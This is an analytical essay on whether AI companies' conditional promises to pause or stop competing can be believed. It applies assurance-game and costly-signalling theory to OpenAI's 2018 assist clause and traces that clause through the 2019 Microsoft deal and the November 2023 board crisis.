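# Promises by AI companies to stop competing, pause or slow down, and whether they can be believed

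## What makes a promise to a rival believable

The leaders of the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have said for years that the technology could do great harm. Many of them add that competition makes the harm more likely, because a company afraid of falling behind has reason to cut its testing short. Some of the companies have tried to ease that fear with public promises. In the assist clause of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it under stated conditions. Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It later made part of that policy depend on what its competitors do.

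Promises like these are conditional commitments, in which a company promises to act in a certain way if a stated event, the trigger, occurs. People who work on AI policy often call them "if-then commitments". *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the term for a way of preparing for AI's risks without slowing development more than necessary. A rival has a narrower interest in such a promise, which is whether it can safely slow down too. If it slows down and the promise turns out to be false, it loses its position. A company that intends to race has a strong reason to make the same promise, because it benefits when its competitors are cautious.

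Most of the theory for judging such promises comes from the study of rival states, much of it from the American political scientist Robert Jervis. Unlike states, companies have courts above them, and they also answer to regulators, investors and employees, but it is unclear whether any of these would enforce a promise made to a competitor. The strategic problems are similar enough for the theory to be useful.

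### Two companies and a race

Suppose that two companies must each choose between being careful, which takes time, and racing. The payoffs, with company A's first in each pair, are these:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies like the top left corner best. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Jervis (1978) used the story in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to open his account of why states arm against each other. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch the stag and eat venison. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase one himself, even though he prefers venison. Voicing his suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others reason to suspect that he will leave too.

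Suppose A thinks the chance that B will be careful is p. Being careful then earns A an average of 4p, and racing earns it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Care is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3. So a company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful will race, even if it sincerely prefers a world in which both are careful.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to build a very capable system takes most of the market, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. It earns 5 rather than 4 against a careful rival, and 2 rather than nothing against a racing one, so the choice no longer depends on p. Both companies race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone cannot solve it, because a company that felt certain of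 its rival's restraint would race to take advantage of it.

Repeated interaction makes a promise somewhat more believable. Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma that goes on indefinitely can be analysed much like a stag hunt. In the numbers above, a company that breaks its promise gains 1 in that round and, if trust never recovers, loses 2 in every later round. But this only restrains a company that expects more rounds, which a company does not if it thinks the first to pass some threshold wins permanently.

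Outsiders cannot tell which of the two games a company thinks it is playing, because the games differ only in whether its leaders value racing against a careful rival at 3 or 5. A promise of restraint is an attempt to raise the rival's p above two thirds, but the payoffs in the table give the rival reason to doubt it. A company that has already decided to race gets 2 if its rival races too, and 3 (or 5) if its rival is careful. Whether or not it plans to race, a company wants its rival to be careful, so it will say whatever brings that about. Economists call such a promise cheap talk, because it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true.

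Jervis's remedy begins with changing the payoffs, because anything that makes mutual restraint more rewarding, or betrayal less damaging, lowers the trust that restraint requires. In the first table, if the careful company could still earn 1 when its rival races, instead of 0, the necessary p would fall from two thirds to one half. If mutual care earned 6 instead of 4, it would fall to two fifths. Jervis puts the most weight on reducing the damage from betrayal, because a side that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does instead of guessing. But a side that is safe because it is much stronger than everyone else, such as a company with a long lead, can also exploit the others, and they will treat its safety as a threat.

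### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis divided evidence about a rival's intentions into signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on shared understanding, and a deceiver can send one as easily as an honest party. An index is behaviour that observers take as evidence in itself, because they think it is tied to the actor's real capabilities or intentions. In his 2000 profile *Robert Jervis*, Snyder describes indices as conduct that is too burdensome, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Snyder traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's work on the credibility of threats and Erving Goffman's sociological study of how people present themselves.

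A company charter is a signal in this sense, and so is a chief executive's remark that a slower pace would be welcome. The number of chips a company orders is closer to an index. So is the way it divides them between safety research and training larger models, or a habit of releasing a product a week after a rival does.

Snyder says that scholars now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead. The older pair of terms is more useful in one respect. An index persuades because observers believe that the behaviour is connected to the intention, and that belief can be wrong, or an actor can exploit it. Once rivals start counting safety researchers as proof of good faith, a company may hire some just to raise the count. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies could show good intentions, lists this kind of drift in what a signal means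 among the main difficulties. Another is "fakeability", or how easily a company can send the signal successfully without doing what it stands for.

The 1978 article is about reassurance under the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. For example, a navy large enough to protect a country's shipping can also raid its neighbour's. A similar problem arises in AI when a laboratory expands to keep a cautious developer at the frontier, because its competitors can see the expansion but not the motive.

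Jervis advises a state in this position to show that it plans to cooperate, to play down what it could gain by exploiting the other side, and to play up what both would gain from restraint. He allows for exaggeration. A deceiver could follow the same advice, so two other devices in the article matter more. Inspection gives warning of trouble, and breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones lets each side see how the other behaved before it risks more. Neither solves the problem that leaders who want peace today "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Jervis also warns that someone who thinks constantly about the security dilemma may mistake a real aggressor for a frightened neighbour.

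The formal theory of costly signals comes from the economist Michael Spence, not from Jervis. In 1973 Spence considered employers who cannot observe how able an applicant is. If able people find schooling easier than others do, a diploma can reveal ability even if the school taught nothing useful for the job. A signal is informative only if sending it is worthwhile for one kind of sender and not for the other. If both kinds of applicant would find a diploma worthwhile, the employer learns nothing from it, however much effort it takes to earn.

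*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) applied this idea to states and distinguished two ways a leader can make a commitment believable. A leader who sinks costs spends something now, whatever happens later, for instance by mobilising troops. A leader who ties hands makes it harmful to back down later, typically by making the commitment in front of an audience that will punish a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the result on bluffing fits poorly with history, in which leaders do seem to bluff.

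Fearon was writing about threats, where the penalty must fall on backing down. With a promise of restraint, it must fall on attacking (or racing) instead. Restraint also costs the honest party money in a way that a successful threat does not. The political scientist Andrew Kydd found that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. There is then some gesture large enough that an untrustworthy party would refuse to make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one would risk making it.

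Scholars disagree about how often such a gesture exists. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe two camps. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two benign states end up competing. Their opponents answer that rational, benign states should always be able to find a signal of the right size. Yoder and Haynes say there has been little empirical work to settle the dispute.

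### The Soviet troop cuts of December 1988

In *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, about a tenth of the total according to the National Security Archive (2018). Until that autumn, Moscow had insisted that both sides cut together. The Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would also withdraw assault-landing and river-crossing units.

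Which units the Soviet Union promised to withdraw mattered more than how many troops. According to a January 1989 Los Angeles Times commentary, *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, it had 14 tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe, so the six due to leave were more than 40% of them, while the 50,000 troops due to leave were only about 10% of the troops there. River-crossing units are much more useful to an army that plans to advance than to one that plans to stay where it is. A Soviet leadership that planned to invade West Germany would therefore have given up more by withdrawing them than one that did not. Spence's diploma is informative because of the same kind of difference.

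In the Politburo minutes of late December, published by the National Security Archive (1988), Gorbachev says that critics had heard plenty of fine words from Moscow "but not a single tank is withdrawn", and that the unilateral cut had changed how the world saw Soviet policy. The cut also caused him political trouble at home. He had kept the numbers from the full Politburo while he persuaded his generals, and the National Security Archive links the army's resentment over the withdrawals to the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

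Even so, the people Gorbachev most wanted to convince were cautious. George H. W. Bush, the president-elect, said he needed time to review the issues. Brent Scowcroft, who became Bush's national security adviser, later dismissed the speech as largely rhetoric. A British Foreign Office minister, quoted in Hansard (1988), welcomed the cuts but noted that they would only reduce the Warsaw Pact's lead in tanks and artillery from roughly 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* reasonably asked whether the Soviet army would destroy the withdrawn tanks, store them, or just park them further back, since parked tanks could return.

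Some sceptics had a deeper objection, which Gorbachev reported to the Politburo. They said that the Soviet system was in crisis and that these steps were forced. He granted that there was some truth in this. If a country can no longer afford its tanks, giving them up is evidence about its finances but reveals very little about its intentions. The same doubt applies to any company that announces a pause when it is short of chips or has nothing ready to launch.

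Observers also differ in what they count as evidence. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests affect which indicators people treat as credible, so a government's political leaders and its intelligence agencies can read the same adversary differently. If she is right, how persuasive a gesture is depends partly on who observes it.

Meanwhile, the people who had to carry out the promise were already changing it. Less than three weeks after Gorbachev's speech, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, complained to the Politburo about a draft from the Ministry of Defence. Gorbachev had promised that the remaining forces would have an unequivocally defensive structure, but in the draft they would only become "more defensive". Shevardnadze wanted a public timetable for the withdrawal and as much openness as possible, and said that the desired effect would otherwise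 be lost. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, replied that there was no need to reveal everything.

### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied these ideas to AI. It was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, where it became a subject of dispute. The paper's four categories come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in two ways. The sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does next. It bears tied-hands costs later, and only if it goes back on its word. If timing and dependence on conduct can vary separately, there must be two more kinds of costly signal.

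| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a breach costs anything | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | Now | Yes: the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

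Quek illustrates a reducible cost with a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters are expensive, but they would reduce the harm from a war, which makes a threat to fight more believable. To make a promise of restraint believable, the sender would instead spend money that it could recover by holding back.

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender loses something if it backs down or fails to keep its word. That definition fits tied hands and, more loosely, reducible costs. It doesn't fit sunk or installment costs, which the sender bears whether or not it keeps its word. This matters because a company can present a large safety budget, which is a sunk cost, as if it were a penalty for breaking a promise, which would tie its hands.

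A public commitment to test models binds a company only if someone will penalize it for skipping the tests. Research on interpretability, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, may pay for itself by improving products, in which case even a company with no intention of restraining itself would fund it. CSET warns that companies may weigh costs differently from governments.

In December 2017, Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. They read a short scenario in which Country X threatens war over a piece of territory, and were told that its signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more credible only at 10, while reducible costs did so at both 2 and 10. The participants were members of the public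 judging threats by imaginary countries, so the result transfers only loosely to AI companies. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a mildly embarrassing penalty makes a promise much more believable than no penalty at all.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the harshest assessment of the four methods, examines how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. In its model, sunk costs and installment costs both fail because an aggressive state gains more from reassuring its rivals than a restrained one does, so it will make any sacrifice that the restrained state would make. Tied hands work better, but the penalty for breaking the promise has to outweigh what the promiser could gain after it has become far more powerful, when today's penalties may look trivial. The promiser's aims can also change,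 either because new people take charge or because of the temptation to use its new power.

They also reach a more hopeful result, which is easy to overlook. If the penalty for a breach is at least as large as the prize, both the restrained state and the aggressive state will make the promise and keep it. The rival is then safe, even though it has learned nothing about which kind of state it faces. So a promise can work by changing the promiser's incentives, without revealing anything about its character.

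Patell and Guest are writing about governments and about the most extreme advantage anyone has imagined. A company that leads its market by six months has much less to gain from breaking a promise. But companies face a similar difficulty, because the value of being ahead may grow every year while the embarrassment of breaking a promise stays about the same.

### A conditional promise in numbers

Suppose an insincere company gains 10 if its rivals believe its promise and loses 50 if someone proves that it broke it. It would lose more than 10 by keeping the promise, so it will only make the promise if it plans to break it. A sincere company gains 12 if its rivals believe it, because it also values the calmer race that follows. It expects to lose 8 by keeping its word, which leaves it 4 ahead, so it makes the promise.

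An insincere company gains 10 by promising and loses 50 if the trigger arrives and someone then proves a breach. Whether it promises depends on the chance of that happening. If the chance is 10%, it expects to lose 5, which is less than it gains, so it makes the same promise as a sincere company and the rival can't tell them apart. If the chance is 30%, it expects to lose 15 and stays silent, so the rival can infer that a company that promises is sincere. The threshold is 20%, where the expected loss equals the gain.

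The 10% chance of a proven breach is the product of two chances, for example a 40% chance that the trigger arrives and a 25% chance that outsiders can then prove a breach. Raising the chance of proof to 75% gives the 30% needed to deter the insincere company from making the promise, and it adds nothing to the honest company's costs. Making the trigger more sensitive works less well because it also raises the honest company's expected cost. If keeping the promise means a pause that costs 20, a 40% chance of having to pause gives an expected cost of 8. Doubling that chance to 80%, with the chance of proof still at 25%, raises the expected cost to 16. The honest company then stays silent, and the insincere one is indifferent between promising and staying silent.

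An upfront payment does little by itself to deter insincere promises, but it can work when a penalty has already removed most of the incentive to make them. At a 10% risk, the insincere company is 5 ahead and the honest one 4 ahead, so any fee large enough to deter the insincere company would also deter the honest one. This is Patell and Guest's objection to sunk costs. At a 15% risk, the insincere company is only 2.5 ahead, so a fee of 3 deters it and still leaves the honest company 1 ahead.

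A larger prize or an editable promise would make lying worthwhile again. At a 30% risk, the expected loss is 15, so the liar stays silent only while being believed is worth less than that. If the company could amend its policy half the time before anyone held it to the old text, the risk would fall to 15% and the expected loss to 7.5, and the liar would promise again. An escape clause, which lets a company relax its commitment if, for example, a rival has not matched it, has much the same effect, because a company that uses one properly has not broken its word. Honest companies also want escape clauses, so including one is weak evidence of bad faith.

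A company can also make a promise sincerely and break it later. Suppose that when the trigger arrives, the pause would cost 45 rather than the expected 20 because the market has grown. Breaking the promise carries a 75% chance of losing 50, for an average cost of 37.5. A company that decides on money alone will now break its promise, because pausing would cost more.

A promise can be believable even if some insincere companies make it too. In the first assurance game, a rival that starts with even odds that the company is sincere needs its confidence to rise above two thirds. If all sincere companies promise, its confidence passes that threshold when fewer than half of the insincere ones do. The 10s and 50s are invented, and nobody knows the true values for any real company, but the calculations lead to five questions about any promise of this kind.

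1. What sets it off? If no event could clearly count as the trigger, the chance of a proven breach is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters.
2. Who decides that the trigger has arrived? A company that is the judge in its own case can put off the finding for as long as the finding would be expensive.
3. What would a breach cost the company? The comparison that counts is with the value of racing on the day the promise falls due, which may be far above its value on the day the company made the promise.
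4. Can outsiders see whether the company has kept its word? Patell and Guest note that a worried rival has to be satisfied about the AI systems it knows of and also that there are no others. CSET adds that openness of this sort pulls against privacy and security.
5. How easily can the company rewrite the promise? If its own leaders can change the text at short notice, a rival has to judge what those leaders will want when the trigger arrives, which is what it was trying to find out in the first place.

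## What OpenAI's promise to stop and assist says

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, published a charter for its work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

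Sam Altman, who became chief executive the following year, sent a draft to Elon Musk on 2 April 2018. Musk, a co-founder who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. In another message collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, sent that December, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. A week before Altman sent the draft, an adviser had told Musk that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. So OpenAI made its promise when it looked likely to trail a competitor, and shortly before it took on investors who would lose money if it stepped aside.

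### Which rival, and how close

OpenAI did not say whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. Presumably it meant its own, and the charter's principles include avoiding uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Almost any company about to build AGI by itself could fail that test. The charter sets no test for "safety-conscious", such as a minimum budget or an outside audit. OpenAI would make both judgments, and if it wanted to keep racing, it could say that the rival had got ahead by taking risks. The condition is reasonable, because stepping aside for a careless company in the lead would only help that company win. But it also means that the promise does not cover the race people have most reason to fear, one against a reckless company.

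Even more depends on the meaning of AGI, which the charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Comparing machines with workers is more concrete than asking whether machines are intelligent, but it leaves a lot open. The humans could be average workers or the best specialists. A system might outperform them by doing the job better, or acceptably at a tenth of the price. A system that needs a person to check on it every hour may or may not count as highly autonomous.

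The word "most" is also ambiguous, because work can be measured by hours or by value. Suppose an economy has 100 hours of work, of which 60 are at a computer and pay $50 an hour, and 40 are physical and pay $25. An AI system outperforms people at 80% of the computer work and none of the physical work. It can do only 48 of the 100 hours, but those hours earn $2,400 of the $4,000 in wages, or 60%. The system is therefore AGI by value but not by hours, so a company that wanted to avoid its duty would count hours.

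In the draft that Musk saw, the definition of AGI ended with "economically-valuable creative work". OpenAI dropped "creative", so the definition now also covers work such as driving, cleaning and nursing. If robots lag behind software, AI will meet this broader definition later, and OpenAI's duty to stop will also apply later.

OpenAI has since used other definitions of AGI. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which it published in 2023, defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which could include systems that can't do physical work. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, had a financial test. Willison, a software developer who has followed the changing definition on his weblog, quotes a report that AGI would arrive under that contract only when OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. In October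 2025 the two companies gave the decision to an independent panel of experts. Neither test applies to the assist clause. OpenAI was able to agree on a number, and later on an outside judge, with a business partner, but its promise to rivals includes neither.

The words "before we do" also require a forecast of OpenAI's own progress. They could mean that the rival must get close to AGI before OpenAI gets close, or that it must be close to finishing first. Suppose the rival is 12 months from AGI and OpenAI is 14 months away. OpenAI would have to stop under the second reading, but might not under the first, because it may have got close before the rival and then fallen behind when a training run failed. Only OpenAI knows what its unreleased models can do, so outsiders would struggle to contradict a claim that it was level with the rival.

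The example trigger is the most exact part of the clause, since it gives a probability and a timeframe. But OpenAI presented it only as what a "typical" condition "might be", and did not say whose estimate counts or whether "success" means any AGI or only a safe one. Much of the evidence about a rival's chances would be inside the rival's laboratory. If OpenAI were reluctant to stop, it could put the chance at 45%. Nobody could prove that estimate wrong, even if the rival succeeded 18 months later, because events with a 45% chance often happen.

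### What OpenAI would have to do

In 2018 OpenAI competed mainly in research. OpenAI (2019) still described its work as developing new technologies, "not commercial products", when it announced OpenAI LP, the company it created to take investors' money. A company that sells products could interpret "stop competing" in several ways. For example, it might stop training larger models but keep selling the ones it has, and use the income to stay ready to compete again. The clause also sets no end date. If the rival stalled after a year, OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether it was free to start again.

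"Start assisting" could mean anything from giving safety advice to handing over researchers, computers and trained models. A company that wanted to do little would offer only advice. More help is not always safer. With twice the computing power, the leader might reach AGI sooner and have less time for precautions, unless it used the extra capacity for testing. The leader might also refuse help, because a company that thinks it is about to win may not want a competitor's staff looking through its research.

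The promise depends on another company's consent because it relies on "case-by-case agreements." If OpenAI did not want to keep the promise, it could propose terms no leader would accept, such as half the seats on the leader's board, or negotiate until the race was over. The charter does not require it to stop competing during the talks. Two leading competitors would also have to find a form of agreement that competition law allows.

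### What its leaders have said it means

OpenAI itself gave the most demanding interpretation in its announcement of OpenAI LP, signed by two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received less or nothing. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the company's duty to the charter came first, at the expense of their financial stakes if necessary. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The announcement therefore identifies who would have decided in 2019, which the charter does not, but "willing to merge" is weaker than the charter's "commit".

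Brockman explained the clause in an interview that spring. He said that if another project was trying to fulfil the same mission and was further ahead, OpenAI would help it succeed rather than try to leapfrog it. He added that the commitment could not be only unilateral and that other serious developers needed to make similar ones. He may have meant that OpenAI's promise depended on theirs, though the charter contains no such condition, or he may just have been urging them to follow.

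OpenAI's later statements commit it to less. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI summarised the clause as one about assisting other organisations "to advance safety instead of racing with them". OpenAI might satisfy that by sharing safety research, without helping anyone build AGI. Altman (2026) does not mention the clause in *Our principles*. He expects "periods" in which OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before continuing its own work, which is not a promise to step aside.

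### Staying at the front

Just after the assist clause, the charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. In principle, OpenAI could keep both commitments by trying to lead while the outcome was open and helping another developer if it lost. The charter's opening allows for this, since OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Leading would also make OpenAI's help more useful, because a laboratory five years behind has little to contribute.

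Staying at the front and being ready to step aside conflict in practice. To stay at the front, OpenAI needs large amounts of capital and people who want to win, and those investors and employees would lose if it stepped aside. If its leaders believe that OpenAI can only do good from the front, they will also find it easy to believe that giving up its place would be bad for the world. Brockman called the balance delicate in 2019 and thought it would be a mistake to go all the way in either direction. Rivals face Jervis's security dilemma, since they have to trust that OpenAI will stop even as it expands.

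### The case for the clause

A runner-up that is three months behind can only win by skipping something, and safety testing is an obvious candidate. If it has promised to stop competing and help the leader, it has nothing to gain from rushing. The leader can also slow down, because its closest rival will not overtake it while it runs its tests. If the assist clause is believable, the leader can put the chance that its rival will be careful close to 100%, far above the two thirds it needs in the earlier payoff table. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the clause when discussing corner-cutting on safety as a collective action problem like the one in that table.

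The promise may have helped even before anything triggered it, by attracting employees who cared about safety. Brockman said in 2019 that belief in the charter was an important part of how OpenAI thought about hiring. Employees who joined because of the promise might protest or resign if the company ignored it, so hiring them could have made it a little harder to break. It is hard to tell how much this clause attracted them, compared with the general mission or the chance to work on interesting problems.

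It may also have been hard to be more precise in 2018. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, two weeks after the charter's planned release, rapid progress by OpenAI's bots at the video game Dota made people there worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. In December, Altman hoped that the company's language systems could write short stories within a year. A technical trigger written then might well have involved video games or robot hands, and would have been useless within a few years.

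The difficulty of foreseeing the technology is a better excuse for the promise's vague description of AGI than for its other gaps. OpenAI could still have named someone to judge whether the promise's conditions had been met, required itself to publish its forecasts, and said whether it would stop during negotiations.

### The case against it

OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making the promise in 2018, but it would have to keep it when it had the most to lose. In 2019 it expected AGI to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees. The promise takes effect when AGI is perhaps two years away, and OpenAI would then have to give up its own attempt to build it. An article in Lawfare that quotes the concern about a race in OpenAI's charter warns that even sincere safety commitments can give way under commercial pressure, and that pressure would be greatest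 at that point.

OpenAI would also be the one to decide whether the promise applies. It would have to find that the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI and is ahead of OpenAI. If each finding has a 70% chance, and they are independent, the chance of all four is only 24%, even if OpenAI judges honestly. If it wanted to avoid keeping the promise, it could deny that any one of the four conditions was met.

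No other leading developer has made the same promise, so nobody has committed to stop if OpenAI is ahead, and a third company may keep going if OpenAI is second. If the leader is three months ahead of OpenAI and four months ahead of the next company, OpenAI's stopping extends the leader's lead over its closest active competitor by one month. The lead would grow much more if the third company had an assist clause too, which is probably why Brockman wanted others to copy OpenAI's. OpenAI could have made its promise conditional on the other leading developers agreeing to do the same, but then it might never have come into force.

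### Two honest readers

In a hypothetical case, a rival releases a model clearly better than anything OpenAI has, and two of OpenAI's directors must decide whether the example trigger has been met. Both want to keep the promise. They agree that the rival is careful and well ahead, and that its AI has an 80% chance of outperforming people at most computer work within two years.

The first director measures work by wages and thinks most wages are paid for computer work. She therefore puts the chance of AGI at 80% and votes to stop. The second thinks a system must also do a good deal of physical work to meet the charter's definition. If the rival masters computer work, he gives it a 50% chance of producing capable robots in time. His estimate is half of 80%, or 40%, so he votes to continue.

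Suppose she accepts his definition. If she puts the chance of the robots at 65% and he raises his to 60%, her total is 52% and his is 48%, so they still vote differently. Whether OpenAI gives up its own attempt at AGI then depends on a gap of five percentage points between two guesses about robots. One bad month at the rival could also bring her estimate below half after OpenAI had already lent it computers and staff.

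A director who never intended to keep the promise could vote with the second director and use all his arguments, and outsiders would be unable to tell the two apart.

### The five questions

The earlier questions about conditional promises have fairly short answers if one goes by the charter's text alone.

1. **What sets it off?** A forecast about another company does. No public event, such as a test result or a product release, would clearly count.
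2. **Who decides?** The charter names nobody, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.
3. **What would a breach cost?** The charter sets no penalty. Any cost would have to come from elsewhere, for example from angry employees or a court.
4. **Can outsiders see whether OpenAI has kept its word?** They could see whether it was still releasing models. They could not see whether its own estimate of a rival's chances had passed 50%, because it never promised to publish one.
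5. **How easily can OpenAI rewrite it?** The charter has no procedure for amendments and no notice period. OpenAI wrote that the charter would guide it throughout AGI's development, which suggests that it meant the promise to last, but nothing in the text prevents a later board from changing it.

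## Whether OpenAI's promise has ever changed its conduct

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions of its assist clause, so nobody has seen it keep the promise or plainly break it. The clause could still have influenced the company in smaller ways. A company that expected to stop competing one day would avoid contracts that prevented it from doing so, warn its investors, and work out in advance how to judge a rival. OpenAI faced such choices several times between 2019 and 2026.

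### The 2019 deal with Microsoft

OpenAI was funded by donations when it wrote the charter. The donations totaled $130.5 million, according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. If OpenAI had stopped competing then, it would have disappointed its donors, but no investor would have lost money.

OpenAI took on investors the following year because of the cost of computing. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter defending its history to California's attorney general, says that GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018. The letter also says the board feared that better-funded companies would overtake OpenAI. OpenAI therefore created the capped-profit company, in which investors could earn only a limited return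 and any further profit would go to the nonprofit.

On paper, the charter still came before profit, and the company's operating agreement repeated that ranking, according to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*. This protected managers who wanted to honour the assist clause, because investors would have struggled to sue them over the lost profit, but it did much less to make reluctant managers honour it.

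Microsoft's investment, which OpenAI announced in July 2019, put the clause under more strain. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an account of the negotiations from a New Yorker profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the assist clause at the top. Altman agreed to that demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

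Amodei now runs a competitor, so his version warrants some caution. His 80% also looks too high. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing and assist, and it could have stopped training models or lent out researchers without merging with anyone. But a merger is the fullest kind of help, and only three months earlier OpenAI had publicly said it was willing to merge. Microsoft also later supplied the supercomputers OpenAI trained its models on, so OpenAI might have had few machines of its own to lend.

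Britain's competition regulator later examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025), Microsoft acknowledged to the regulator that it had been able to "materially influence" OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI insists that Microsoft has never controlled it. Both can be true, and influence well short of control could be enough to keep OpenAI in a race.

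Willison recounts that under another term of the partnership, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. While that term lasted, apparently until April 2026, OpenAI could have built AGI and declined to sell it. But the term would not have freed OpenAI to step aside under the assist clause. That clause takes effect when a rival is merely close to AGI, and Microsoft's rights would still have been in force at that point.

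The clause had some effect in 2019 as one employee's bargaining demand, but by Amodei's account it did not stop OpenAI from signing a contract that conflicted with it. He and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic. If the dispute contributed to their departure, the clause helped create a competitor that OpenAI may now have to assist.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. One of the disputes beforehand was about CSET's paper on costly signals, which Toner had co-written while she was a director. The paper treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, as a sign of restraint, and linked OpenAI's release of ChatGPT to other companies cutting corners. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded Toner. He told colleagues in an email that the paper was dangerous to the company, which the Federal Trade Commission, a US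 regulator, was then investigating. Toner defended it as academic work. In 2024 she said that Altman had then lied to other directors to try to remove her from the board.

OpenAI's directors could apply the assist clause only if they concluded that a competitor was safety-conscious. Toner had only suggested in an academic paper that a competitor had been more careful over one product launch, and the chief executive treated that as an attack on the company. A director who tried to invoke the clause could have expected a much angrier response.

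The paper was at most one cause of the dismissal. Toner testified in the trial of Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", according to Fortune (2026), and that the process began when Sutskever confided his own concerns to her. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about them for about a year. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. thezvi dismisses the review as too narrow and complains that no report of it ever came out. But nobody on either side says the directors removed Altman because a rival was nearing AGI.

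Within days the board was discussing a merger with Anthropic. News reports that week said the directors had approached Amodei about combining the companies and taking Altman's job, and that he declined. Sutskever gave a fuller account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He did not know which side had made the first contact, but he remembered a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which they would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said that he was unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were more favourable, Toner most of all. He recalled that the talks ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner has disputed his account.

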